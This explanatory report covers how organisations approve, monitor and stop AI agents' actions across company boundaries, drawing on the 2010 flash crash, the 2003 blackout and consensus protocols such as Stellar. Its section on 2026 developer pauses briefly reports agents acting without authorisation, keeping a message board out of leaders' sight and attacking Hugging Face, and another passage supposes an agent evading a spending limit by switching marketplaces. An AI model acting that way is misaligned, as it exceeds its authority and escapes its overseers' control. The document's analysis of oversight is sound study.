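Schrock considers a misleading display the most serious risk. Suppose the manager's screen shows an order for $3,000 while she signs one for $30,000. The receipt later proves what she signed, but the goods may already have gone. A second signature doesn't help much if the other manager looks at the same false screen, because both managers then make the same error, the problem that also weakened the two-out-of-three rule. For the most valuable actions, Schrock would therefore show the amount and recipient on a second display that the operator of the approval system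 doesn't control.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft that expires on 7 January 2027. Schrock's company develops the protocol. The protocol's programs for checking receipts are written in three programming languages but come from one project. In July 2026 another organisation announced that it was writing an independent version. According to the draft, the reference software lacks some required features, including the rule that downgrades a directory signed only by the operator.

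### Attestations from several institutions

Someone who approves an order may be unable to verify the facts behind it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent collect signed statements from whoever holds each fact. The idea comes from medical prescribing, where a doctor needs a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a different source.

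The agent first declares what it wants to do. A governance hub gives the request a unique number and lists the evidence it needs. The agent then collects a signed attestation from each source, with that number and an expiry time inside the signed text. The hub checks the attestations against a fixed policy and refuses the request if anything is missing, out of date or wrong. Otherwise, it carries out the action or gives the agent narrow permission to do so.

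In one example, an agent is trying to release new software. The testing system has to confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code. The review system has to confirm two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scanner has to confirm that it found no serious flaws. The agent can't forge these confirmations because it doesn't hold the signing keys of the systems that issue them.

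Requiring an attestation from every source gives less protection against a single mistake than requiring all three reviewers to approve. The reviewers in the earlier example all judged the same question, so each could catch another's error, whereas each source here checks something different. If the only thing wrong with the software is a security flaw, and the scanner misses such flaws 10% of the time, the release goes ahead 10% of the time rather than 0.1%, because the testing system doesn't check for the flaw. If each source wrongly withholds its attestation 10% of the time, 27.1% of sound releases are still blocked. The arrangement makes up for this only if each source is much better at its own check than a general reviewer would be.

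Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub verifies who signed a statement, not whether the statement is true. If a facility had attested to PIP's quality system in this way, its signature would still have been valid. An attested fact can also change between the check and the action, although a short expiry time limits this risk. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each have the required paperwork.

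Companies that don't trust each other would have to agree on who runs the hub and writes its policy. Alternatively, each could run its own hub and require attestations from the other. For example, the supplier's hub would release the servers only with a signed statement from the buyer's finance system. Both companies would keep the final say, but there would be a delay whenever either system was unavailable. The existing software is a proof of concept, with no results from real use.

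### Regional authorities under one root

The most ambitious of these designs would have public-style authorities approve agents' actions. In Aylward (2026), *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)*, regional hubs in places such as North America and Europe certify agents and approve their critical actions. Software that the agent can't modify intercepts each critical action and requests approval from the agent's hub, unless a stored policy already allows the action. The hub can allow the action, deny it or defer it to a human. High-risk approvals need agreement from at least two regions, and the hubs check each other's logs every hour.

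The degree of control rises over five tiers, from chatbots to military systems. In the second-highest tier, which includes critical infrastructure, the sample settings give a hub 100 milliseconds to answer. That is too short for human review, so software would make nearly all these decisions. The two regions would add much less protection if they ran the same software with the same policy.

When an agent proposes to update itself, a panel of five different AI systems assesses the change. If at least three consider it low-risk, the hub approves it automatically. If any system flags it as high-risk, or the systems disagree, the change goes to a human board, where, for example, three of five members must sign. The two rules conflict when the panel splits three to two.

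If each of the five AI systems independently misjudges a dangerous update 10% of the time, a majority vote will miss about 0.9% of dangerous updates. Letting any one system send an update to the humans would miss only 0.001%, but with the same rate of false alarms it would also send them 41% of the harmless ones. That extra work matters because Aylward introduced the panel partly to spare human reviewers from exhaustion. These figures assume that the five systems make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful if they come from a few developers.

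The hubs in the AIGA draft all depend on one offline root authority that vouches for their certificates, even though the draft describes them as federated. It doesn't specify who would control that root, and whoever did could decide which regions to recognise. The design also relies on internet providers and cloud companies to cut off agents that break the rules. None of this exists yet, and AIGA is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed. The IETF has archived the 2025 version as expired, and the 2026 version was due to expire on 30 July.

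### Finding out whether approvals are sound

Receipts, attestations and hubs can establish who approved an action and exactly what they approved. To learn whether the approval was any good, an organisation needs evidence about the reviewer's past decisions. Schrock suggests that companies measure how long approvers take to sign and how often they refuse. With the approvers' prior consent, companies could also run drills in which the displayed action differs from the real one, to see whether the approvers notice.

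An organisation that relies on another could ask for such results or send test cases itself. Suppose it submits 20 requests it knows to be harmful. A reviewer who wrongly approves 10% of harmful requests will let two through on average, and has only about a 1% chance of letting through six or more. A reviewer who wrongly approves 30% will let through six on average. Even a small test can therefore identify a very weak reviewer, but distinguishing a good one from an excellent one would take many more cases. The reviewer must not know which requests are tests, or it can prepare for them, as PIP did for its eight announced inspections.

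## Stopping an activity that crosses organisations

Even a reviewer that passes such tests will sometimes approve something harmful, and someone then has to stop an activity already under way. Each organisation can stop its own part. In the server purchase, the buyer stopped its part at 9 a.m., but the servers still left the supplier's warehouse at 1 p.m.

A local stop can also shift the problem to other organisations. Suppose three companies each own a power line into the same city. Each line carries 80 megawatts and can safely carry 100. One company notices a fault and disconnects its line. The city uses as much electricity as before, so the other two lines now carry 120 megawatts each. Their owners disconnect them to prevent damage, and the city goes dark, although every company followed a sensible rule for its own line.

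Share trading and electricity have each had a large failure in which local stops played a part, and governments investigated both in detail.

### The share crash of 6 May 2010

In the United States, the same share can be traded on many exchanges, and in 2010 each exchange had its own rules for slowing trading. When a share's price moved too far too fast, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) switched from automatic trading to a slower manual auction, to give more buyers time to appear. The other exchanges kept trading at full speed. The NYSE still displayed a price during a slow-down, but other exchanges could bypass it, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators.

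The sharpest fall began in futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), an investment company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its software sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. As other traders rushed to resell what they had bought, volume rose, and the software sold faster.

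Between 2:40 and 2:45 the contract fell from 1,113 points to 1,056. The futures exchange, CME, then paused trading in it for five seconds. CME's software does this when the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and move the price by more than six points. The price began to recover as soon as trading resumed. Unlike the NYSE's slow-downs, this pause stopped all trading in the contract, because it could not be traded anywhere else.

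CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reports that the NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture at 2:46:10, but that both shares kept falling as orders went to other exchanges. Procter & Gamble, which had traded above $60, reached its low of $39.37 after another 83 seconds. Accenture, which had traded at nearly $40, fell to one cent after another 104 seconds. CME had an interest in drawing attention away from futures, but the regulators' price records confirm how far the two shares fell.

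A share can sell for a cent because of "stub quotes". Firms called market makers had to offer to both buy and sell, and some quoted absurd prices at which they never expected to trade. Once the genuine buyers had gone, automatic sell orders reached these firms' very low offers to buy. Buy orders likewise reached very high offers to sell, and shares in Sotheby's briefly sold for almost $100,000.

Another local rule may have made buyers harder to find. Just before 2:40, Nasdaq and BATS stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca because it had repeatedly failed to reply within one second. The rules allowed this, and it protected their customers from delays, but it also cut those customers off from buyers on NYSE Arca, the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds. These funds accounted for 227 of the 326 securities in which exchanges later cancelled trades, but the preliminary report doesn't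 establish that the lost connection was the reason.

After the market closed, the exchanges had to agree on a common rule for cancelling trades, as the SEC told Congress that month. They chose to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. In total, they cancelled 20,761 trades. When an error affects only one or a few securities, they typically use a threshold of 10% to 20%.

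| Where the trade took place | Trades from 2:40 to 3:00 p.m. | Cancelled trades |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 2.05 million | 12,306 |
| NYSE Arca | 1.11 million | 4,903 |
| Outside the exchanges | 1.10 million | 1,816 |
| BATS | 1.18 million | 1,094 |
| NYSE | 1.04 million | 0 |

Smaller exchanges cancelled the remaining 642. Investors could not have known the cancellation threshold when they traded. One who sold a $40 share for $15.50 got it back, while one who sold the same share for $16.50 had to accept the loss.

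None of the cancelled trades took place on the NYSE, which suggests that its slow-downs protected trades on its own exchange. It is less clear whether they helped or harmed the wider market. Some people told the regulators that the slow-downs drove sellers to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others said they attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. But about 83% of the securities with cancelled trades didn't trade on the NYSE at all, so its slow-downs can't have affected them directly.

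The final report puts more emphasis on the trading firms. Many had software that stopped trading when prices moved too sharply, each with its own trigger. Stopping made each firm safer, and one firm's withdrawal has little effect on the market, but when many withdraw at once, the remaining sellers can find hardly any buyers.

### One pause for every exchange

Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC was working with the exchanges on a common limit for individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first version, a trial originally due to end in December 2010. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. Because the pause applied on every exchange, sellers could no longer avoid a pause by sending their orders to another exchange.

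A more precise rule, called limit up–limit down, began to replace this one in 2013. For most large shares, it normally forbids trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, no exchange may trade the share below $95. If the market stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses everywhere for five minutes. The rule therefore blocks trades at prices such as one cent, which exchanges had to cancel afterwards in 2010.

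When prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, the common rule caused 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Traders value a fund by the shares it holds. With some of those shares paused or not yet open, traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Exchanges could also restart trading at different times. A later change required the other exchanges to wait until a share's main exchange had reopened it.

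A separate limit stops the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A group of exchanges and trading firms studied those days and concluded that the limit had worked as intended. Those days are better evidence that exchanges can stop together than that stopping reduced losses, because nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the pauses. The events of 2015 suggest that organisations need to coordinate the restart as carefully as the stop.

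### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Utilities each ran their own area of the power grid in the north-east of North America. Regional coordinators each oversaw several utilities, and an industry body called NERC wrote voluntary reliability rules. On 14 August 2003, four of these organisations each had part of the information about a growing problem in Ohio.

| Organisation | Role | What it saw | What it missed |
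|---|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | Utility serving Cleveland and Akron | Phone calls about failing lines | New alarms, because its alarm software had failed at 2:14 p.m. |
| MISO | FirstEnergy's regional coordinator | Data from part of the region | A reliable overall picture, because its analysis software was not working properly |
| American Electric Power (AEP) | Neighbouring utility | A line it shared with FirstEnergy switch off and on again at 2:27 | The state of FirstEnergy's other lines |
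| PJM | AEP's regional coordinator | A risk of overload on the shared line | The loss of a nearby FirstEnergy line |

AEP called FirstEnergy about the shared line at 2:32. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and didn't realise that their screens were out of date. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) reports that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew that servers had failed but didn't tell the operators that the alarms had stopped.

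If FirstEnergy's operators had known that their monitoring system had failed, they could have asked MISO and the neighbouring utilities to watch FirstEnergy's lines more closely. But NERC notes that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO that it had lost such an important system. Such a requirement would have helped only if someone in the control room had first recognised the failure.

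Three of the area's main lines then failed after touching trees, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 3:35, AEP and PJM were discussing how to relieve the shared line, unaware that the second line had failed three minutes earlier. At 3:36, MISO called FirstEnergy to warn it what would happen if the second line failed, not knowing that it already had. MISO learned of the first failure only that evening, when staff reviewed the records. The organisations were in contact throughout the afternoon, but they were working from outdated information about the grid.

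By then somebody needed to cut off customers to reduce the load. FirstEnergy had the authority to do this in its own area, and NERC's policies gave MISO the authority to direct it. Neither acted, because neither understood how serious the situation was. Investigators later calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron would have prevented the wider collapse.

At 4:05:57 p.m., automatic equipment disconnected another major line. The line had no fault, but the overload produced readings that looked like a fault. As in the example of the three lines, the power moved elsewhere and overloaded other equipment. Within about seven minutes, much of the region had lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the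 United States had no power for four days, and the blackout cost the country between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The 1,500 megawatts are 2.4% of that demand. Judged by megawatts alone, cutting them would have been worthwhile if the operators saw more than a 2.4% chance of the full blackout. But a utility that considers only its own customers will demand stronger evidence. If FirstEnergy expected to lose a hypothetical 5,000 megawatts of its own in a collapse, it would cut 1,500 only if the chance of collapse exceeded 30%. Its operators would also have had to answer for a deliberate cut, even though nobody could have proved that it prevented a blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force therefore recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut off customers under approved guidelines.

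### From voluntary rules to penalties

FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules, including one that required it to warn others of an emergency. The Task Force's first recommendation was to make such rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. The Task Force also wanted a funding source that would make NERC independent of the companies it oversaw, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004).

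The US Congress passed the necessary law in 2005. It allowed the federal energy regulator to approve NERC's standards, which had been voluntary, and make them binding. The first 83 took effect in June 2007. Utilities kept control of their own equipment, but a company that broke a standard could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

Mandatory rules did not ensure that grid operators recognised risks from outside their own systems. On 8 September 2011 a technician's mistake in Arizona cut off one power line, and 11 minutes later about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had no power. The official inquiry found that operators had again failed to see how events on neighbouring systems would affect their own. Regulators could now fine the companies involved, but they did so only after the blackout.

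The power to cut load worked better in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down many power plants and gas supplies in Texas. The state's grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of load and avoided an uncontrolled collapse that was a few minutes away. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, some for days, and more than 200 people died. Ten years earlier, investigators had recommended preparing power plants for such cold, but the recommendations were voluntary.

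North America went at least two decades without another cascade as large as the one in 2003, but such events were already rare, so this is only modest evidence that the reform worked. The Texas case shows more clearly what a stop requires. One body could see the whole grid and give orders that utilities had to follow, and it had practised doing so, but it still had no harmless way to stop supplying electricity.

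### Withdrawing an agent's permission

A company can quickly stop its own agent by switching off the software that runs it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness. The company can also build approval checkpoints into the harness. Switching it off prevents the agent's next action, but does not undo an order that a supplier has already accepted or stop another company's agent working on a part of the job that the first agent delegated. To stop that agent, the other company has to learn that the permission has been withdrawn.

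In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer corrects a purchase limit from $20,000 to $10,000. Suppose that on Monday the buyer issues its agent a digital credential stating the higher limit, and at 2 p.m. on Tuesday it corrects the limit in its own records. At 11 a.m. on Wednesday, the agent accepts an offer of $16,000. The marketplace checks the credential and accepts the order, because the credential is genuine and states a limit of $20,000.

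One remedy is to issue credentials that expire quickly. If each lasts an hour, the agent has to request a new one by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, and the new one will contain the lower limit. If corrections come at random moments, an old credential stays usable for half an hour on average. Five-minute credentials cut the longest delay to five minutes, but a company with 100 agents then has to issue 28,800 a day. If its issuing service fails, all of its agents lose their permissions within five minutes, including those in the middle of useful work.

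The other remedy is for the buyer to tell the marketplace about the change. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation can send security events to another, such as a notice that a user's login is no longer valid. The marketplace first subscribes to events from the buyer. On Tuesday at 2 p.m. the buyer's system sends a signed message that the agent's permissions have changed. The marketplace checks the signature, finds the agent's account and refuses any new commitment above $10,000.

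This takes seconds when it works, but a message can get lost, and the framework doesn't require the recipient to act on it. A marketplace might keep the agent's old permission until its staff have investigated. Short-lived credentials, by contrast, expire even if every message fails. Using both methods limits the damage if one fails. Neither helps with a counterparty that never checks credentials, and such counterparties are likely in an open environment.

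Reid and colleagues recommend a confirmation just before the agent commits, but even this leaves a small gap. The agent could check its limit at 11:00:00, the buyer could lower it at 11:00:01, and the order could go through at 11:00:02. The marketplace can close the gap by checking the limit and recording the order as a single step, so that any change to the limit comes either before both or after both.

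Someone also has to bear the loss if the message arrives late. Under the common-law rule of apparent authority, a company may have to honour what its representative agreed if it led the other party to believe the representative had permission. Courts have applied this rule mainly to people. If they treat AI agents similarly, the buyer would probably have to honour the $16,000 order unless the supplier knew about the lower limit. The buyer would then have good reason to send corrections promptly, and the supplier would have less reason to look for them.

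### Cooling-off periods and automatic limits

A shared platform can delay a transaction long enough for a late correction to stop it. Suppose the marketplace treats every order above $10,000 as provisional for 24 hours, during which either side can cancel and the supplier must not ship. In the server purchase, the two agents would still agree at 9 a.m., but the servers would still be in the warehouse when the procurement manager refused at 3 p.m. The supplier's own timeout rule would no longer determine whether the order went ahead.

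Besides losing a day, the supplier bears the risk that the market price will fall during the delay. If the price of the servers drops from $30,000 to $28,500 overnight, the buyer can cancel, order again and save $1,500. The supplier will probably raise its prices to cover this risk. A cancellation fee of $300 would discourage frivolous cancellations, but not one that saves the buyer $1,500. The marketplace could instead allow cancellation only for lack of authority, but it would then need some way to check the reason.

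Cooling-off periods also have to be coordinated along a supply chain. Suppose the supplier orders the servers from a manufacturer as soon as the buyer agrees, and that order becomes final after 12 hours. If the buyer cancels after 20 hours, the supplier can no longer cancel its own order and has to keep the servers. The manufacturer's period therefore has to last at least as long as the buyer's, plus the time it takes the supplier to pass on the cancellation. For an irreversible action, such as sending confidential data, the waiting period has to come before the action.

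Automatic limits deal with faster errors. Suppose a fault makes a purchasing agent order $30,000 of servers every minute, or $1.8 million in an hour. If the marketplace requires human confirmation before a company can commit more than $100,000 in an hour, it blocks the fourth order and limits the total to $90,000. But an agent that treats the block as an obstacle may move to another marketplace, as sellers of Accenture shares moved to other exchanges. Across ten marketplaces with the same limit, it could commit $900,000 in the hour.

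To enforce one limit, the marketplaces would have to keep a running total of each company's purchases. They would need to recognise the company under every account it uses and tell their competitors how much it buys. Stock exchanges had an easier task, because they already shared price data and answered to one regulator.

A common limit can also stop too much activity at once. If many suppliers use agents built on the same model, an odd price could make all those agents stop selling together, as the trading firms did in 2010. A hospital buying medicines may not be able to wait for them to restart. The platform should decide in advance which orders can bypass a pause and who handles them by hand. It also needs a procedure for restarting, since releasing thousands of delayed orders together could trigger the limit again.

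### The developers' pauses of 2026

Developers have also stopped whole programmes of work. OpenAI stopped research and training after incidents involving its agents in 2026, and Anthropic delayed new models by six weeks.

The leaders handling an earlier stop at OpenAI didn't know about the agents' message board. OpenAI ended that stop after only two days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. As with the shares in 2015, the stop worked but the restart caused the trouble. In response to that mistake, OpenAI later began examining each workload before resuming it.

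None of these decisions bound another developer. Google and Meta had also disclosed unauthorised actions by their agents, but neither company had to stop anything when OpenAI or Anthropic did. How much this matters depends on what a pause is for. If OpenAI stops a test because its agents might break into other companies' systems, those agents are no longer a threat, whatever its rivals do. A pause meant to give society more time to prepare for a new capability may not achieve that, because a rival can develop the same capability in the meantime.

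Suppose one developer would reach a dangerous capability in 10 weeks and its closest rival in 14. If only the leader pauses for six weeks, it reaches the capability in week 16, but the rival still reaches it in week 14, so the pause delays the first arrival by four weeks. In general, a pause by the leader alone delays the first arrival by the length of the pause or of the lead, whichever is shorter. A pause by the rival alone does not delay it. If both pause for six weeks, the first arrival is delayed by six weeks.

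This is the argument for joint pacing, in which developers agree to slow down together. It also explains why a developer might be reluctant to slow down first, since in the example the leader falls two weeks behind. The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and doesn't speed up in response. If the leader's published work normally helps the rival, a pause could delay both.

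Anthropic's promise to delay if it has strong evidence that its closest competitors have contained the risk is a partial substitute for an agreement. If two developers both made this promise and both contained the risk, but neither could verify that the other had, each would lack the evidence that triggers its promise. Both could then continue without breaking it. FirstEnergy and its neighbours had a similar difficulty in 2003, when each acted on incomplete information about the others' lines.

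A common pause would need a trigger that every developer measures the same way, a minimum length, and a rule for when work may restart. Stock exchanges have all of these, under a regulator that can approve and enforce them. Developers that agreed to withhold products would also face antitrust risk. In December 2026, months after the first pauses, OpenAI was still calling for common standards, according to InfoCom. It had stopped more work than any other company, but there was still no common rule that would make its rivals stop too.

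## Reaching a joint decision without a coordinator

Suppose two developers are each willing to pause training on Monday, but only if the other does too. With no regulator to set the date, they have to agree by exchanging messages. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s because computers in a network often have to agree without one of them being in charge. Researchers have proved which kinds of agreement are possible and how many participants each kind needs.

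### The two generals

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) retells a story that the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. Neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too.

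General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. The confirmation also arrives, but B doesn't know that, and B knows that A won't attack without it. A therefore has to confirm the confirmation, and so on, so the generals never attack even though every message gets through.

If messages can be lost, no plan can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose one could, and take the plan that needs the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and the plan would work without it. Repeating the argument removes every message, but a plan with no messages cannot work because general B would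 never have heard of the attack.

The generals lack what Halpern and Moses call common knowledge, where both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each message adds at most one level of this knowledge. As a result, any plan that guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone also guarantees that neither ever attacks, a theorem given in *Common knowledge revisited*.

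The theorem rules out certainty, but the generals could accept a small risk. If the enemy captures one messenger in ten, A could send three and attack regardless, and B could attack if any of them arrived. The chance that A attacks alone would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. A developer could reasonably take such a risk, because if it pauses alone for a day, it loses a day's work and can then restart. A company about to make an irreversible payment has more reason to hesitate. Halpern and Moses also show that weaker kinds of shared knowledge are often attainable, including one that lets both sides act within a fixed time of each other.

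### How many members it takes to survive a liar

Both generals in that story are honest, and only the messenger is unreliable. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) instead assumes that every message arrives but some members of the group are faulty. A faulty member can do anything, by malfunction or on purpose, including telling different members different things.

Suppose companies A, B and C have to decide whether to cut off an agent on a platform they share. A sends its decision to the other two, who then compare what they received. B hears "cut it off" from A, but C reports that A told it to leave the agent running. B can't tell whether C is lying or A told them different things. If C is lying, B should follow A, so B has to follow A whenever the two messages conflict like this. C reasons the same way and follows the message it received from A. If A lied,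 B therefore cuts the agent off while C leaves it running.

Adding a fourth company, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each collect all three versions of A's message and follow the majority. If C lies, B and D each still have two true versions and one false one. If A lies, the other three are honest and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to agree despite *f* faulty ones, which means four members for one faulty member, seven for two and ten for three.

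This result assumes that every message arrives, that recipients know who sent it, and that they can tell when one is missing. To detect a missing message, they need a limit on how long messages can take and clocks that roughly agree. They also need a default order to use when no message comes, which Lamport and colleagues set to "retreat". The method can also be slow, because messages may have to pass through *f* + 1 steps. If a person at each company takes a day to reply, a group that wants to tolerate three liars could need four days.

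Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem easier. If A signs its messages, C can't misreport them, and B and C can expose A by comparing two contradictory signed orders. Lamport and colleagues show that a group can then reach agreement with any number of faulty members, but this requires a time limit. Without one, the group can't tell a faulty member from a slow one, so it has to be able to decide after hearing from only *N* − *f* of its *N* members. Any two sets of that size share at least *N* − 2*f* members. To ensure that at least one of these is honest, *N* − 2*f* has to be greater than *f*, which again requires at least 3*f* + 1 members. Companies that wait for busy managers often have no firm time limit, so they should plan for at least 3*f* + 1 members.

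### Letting each member choose whose agreement it needs

A group can check that it has 3*f* + 1 members only if everyone agrees who belongs to it. Otherwise one company could register a hundred agents and outvote the rest. *The Stellar Consensus Protocol* (Mazières, 2015) proposed federated Byzantine agreement, which needs no central membership list. Each member chooses one or more sets of members, called quorum slices, whose agreement is enough to convince it. A quorum is a group that contains at least one slice for each of its members, so it can decide without anyone outside it. A hundred fake agents have no influence if no real member includes them in a slice.

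This freedom can lead to contradictory decisions, as an example with four organisations shows.

| What each organisation requires | Smallest groups that can decide | Can honest groups reach opposite decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B need only each other, and so do C and D | A with B, C with D | Yes |
| Each needs any one of the other three | Any two | Yes |
| Each needs any two of the other three | Any three | No, even if one organisation is faulty |

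In the first case, A and B could approve an agent's request while C and D refuse it, even if everyone is honest and follows the rules. In the last case, any two deciding groups share at least two organisations. Even if one of these lies, the other will not support contradictory decisions.

*Fast and secure global payments with Stellar* (Lokhava, Losa and colleagues, 2019) states that two honest members can be sure of agreeing only if every quorum that includes one of them shares at least one honest member with every quorum that includes the other. This overlap prevents contradictory decisions but doesn't ensure that anyone reaches a decision. For that, each honest member also needs a quorum made up entirely of honest members, as *On the Minimal Knowledge Required for Solving Stellar Consensus* (2023) explains.

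Members can satisfy the overlap condition without having equal influence. Suppose A and B need agreement from each other and from C to decide, while C and D need only each other's agreement. If everyone is honest, all four will agree, but C and D can decide by themselves and leave A and B to follow or wait. If C lies, it can lead A and B to a different decision from D's.

If the groups that members rely on don't overlap, a network can split into separate clusters. Losa, Gafni and Mazières show that each cluster can still agree internally and keep making decisions. If American and Chinese developers each relied only on developers in their own country, the two groups could follow orderly procedures and still reach opposite decisions about the same danger.

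Because members choose their slices separately, somebody has to check whether the resulting groups overlap. *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) classes this problem as NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for every large network. Thirty members can form more than a billion groups. Lokhava and colleagues can check a network of 20 to 30 members in seconds using shortcuts. But for the check, each member has to disclose whose agreement it requires, which some companies might prefer to keep confidential.

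### The payment network that stopped

Stellar, a payment network, has used federated agreement since 2015. Computers called validators agree on a new batch of transactions about every five seconds. If they can't agree, nobody can send a payment.

In *Is Stellar As Secure As You Think?*, Kim, Kwon and Kim (2019) examined the slices of Stellar's 62 validators in January 2019, when about 37 organisations ran them. Eighteen validators were already offline. The researchers calculated what would happen if two more failed, both run by the Stellar Development Foundation, the organisation behind the network. Those 20 failures would leave another 28 validators without enough partners to reach agreement. That would block 12 more, and then the last two. The whole network would stop, although 42 validators were still working.

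Nobody had given the foundation this position. Operators tended to choose validators they knew or did business with, and every slice included at least one of the foundation's three. Few operators reconsidered their choices, and 53 of the 62 validators never changed their slices in a month of weekly checks.

Mazières (2019), in *Safety vs. Liveness in the Stellar Network*, accepted that the network was too centralised but objected that the study did not distinguish between a network halting and reaching contradictory decisions. Contradictory records could let someone spend the same money twice, which is much worse than a payment delayed by a halt. An earlier Stellar system had split into conflicting records, according to the Stellar Development Foundation's *Stellar consensus protocol*. Mazières added that operators had already improved the network so that the foundation could no longer halt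 it.

A month later, on 15 May 2019, the network stopped for 67 minutes. Lokhava and colleagues, most of whom worked for the foundation, trace the halt partly to the reaction to the study. To make the foundation less important, operators had enlarged their slices, so each validator now needed more of the others to be working. A popular monitoring tool also overestimated how reliable validators were, and a software bug prevented some of them from catching up. According to Stellar Development Foundation's *Network halt*, the final trigger was the company Keybase taking its validator offline for maintenance while others were already failing. The network no longer needed the foundation's validators, but it could now halt while they were still running, a trade-off that Stellar's co-founder Jed McCaleb acknowledged in The Block's *Stellar was down for 2 hours* (2019).

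The halt kept the records consistent, but during the restart some validators began to diverge because operators changed their settings separately and in a hurry. The foundation describes a similar problem shortly after the halt, when only four parties remained at the core of the network and two of them no longer had enough overlap with the other two. This is close to the first case in the table. Lokhava and colleagues report that operators had to shut down the diverging validators by hand and resubmit those validators' transactions. Luckily, none of those transactions conflicted.

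The developers then simplified the settings and added a check that simulates the worst mistake each organisation could make and warns operators if it could split the network. According to the Stellar Development Foundation's *Statement on Halted SDF Validators* (2021), the foundation's own validators stopped for more than ten hours in April 2021, but the rest of the network kept processing payments. One incident is modest evidence, but it suggests that the network had become less dependent on the foundation.

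### What organisations can do that computers can't

Organisations can reach agreement in ways that these theorems leave out. Two managers on the telephone can hear each other agree, which is close to making a plan in the same room. A manager can also interpret an odd message, for example by ringing to check when a customer that usually buys four servers orders 4,000.

Organisations can also decide in advance who bears the risk of a lost message. Under the postal rule in English contract law, posting a letter of acceptance normally creates a contract even if the letter never arrives. The two sides may still act differently, but a court can decide who must pay for the loss. This approach works for late deliveries and unpaid invoices but helps little if one side has already released confidential data.

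The theorems also leave out much of what organisations disagree about. Four honest developers can read the same test result and reach different conclusions about how dangerous a model is. Even if they agree on the danger, they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable in return for cheaper medicines or better software. None of them is faulty in the technical sense, and adding members won't settle the argument. If they agree to follow a majority vote, a reliable protocol will ensure that everyone records the same result, but the result may still be unwise.

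Lamport and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They don't define a "bad plan", and they point out that their method ensures everyone uses the same information but doesn't ensure that the information is true. They also argue that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice could be called bad. This is weak reassurance for AI, because developers could be evenly divided over releasing a model that later causes a catastrophe.

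Stellar can avoid such arguments because its members mostly need to agree on which valid transactions to process next. If they propose different sets, the software takes the one with the most operations. No similarly neutral rule can decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

A shared AI model can also weaken a group, much as a shared risk score weakens multiple reviews. Ten organisations can still reach a joint decision if three of them are faulty. But if the ten rely on only three models, at least four must use the same one, and a single flaw in that model could make all four fail.

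### Why stopping needs less agreement than proceeding

Two organisations can each decide to stop without conflict, but two groups that each decide to proceed may carry out incompatible plans. The groups therefore need members in common to proceed safely, while any organisation can withhold its own part without consulting the others. Similarly, in the two generals problem, staying in camp is the only choice a general can safely make without knowing what the other will do.

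Mazières gives formulas for the trade-off when all members follow the same rule. If *T* of *N* members must agree, and *T* is more than half, the group is protected from contradictory decisions with up to 2*T* − *N* − 1 faulty members. It can still reach a decision with up to *N* − *T* faulty members. For a group of ten, this gives:

| Members who must agree | Faulty members it can have without risking contradictory decisions | Faulty members it can have and still decide |
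|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 |

Requiring all ten members to agree gives the most protection against contradictions and lets any one member stop the group. However, one broken computer or absent manager can also stop the group by accident.

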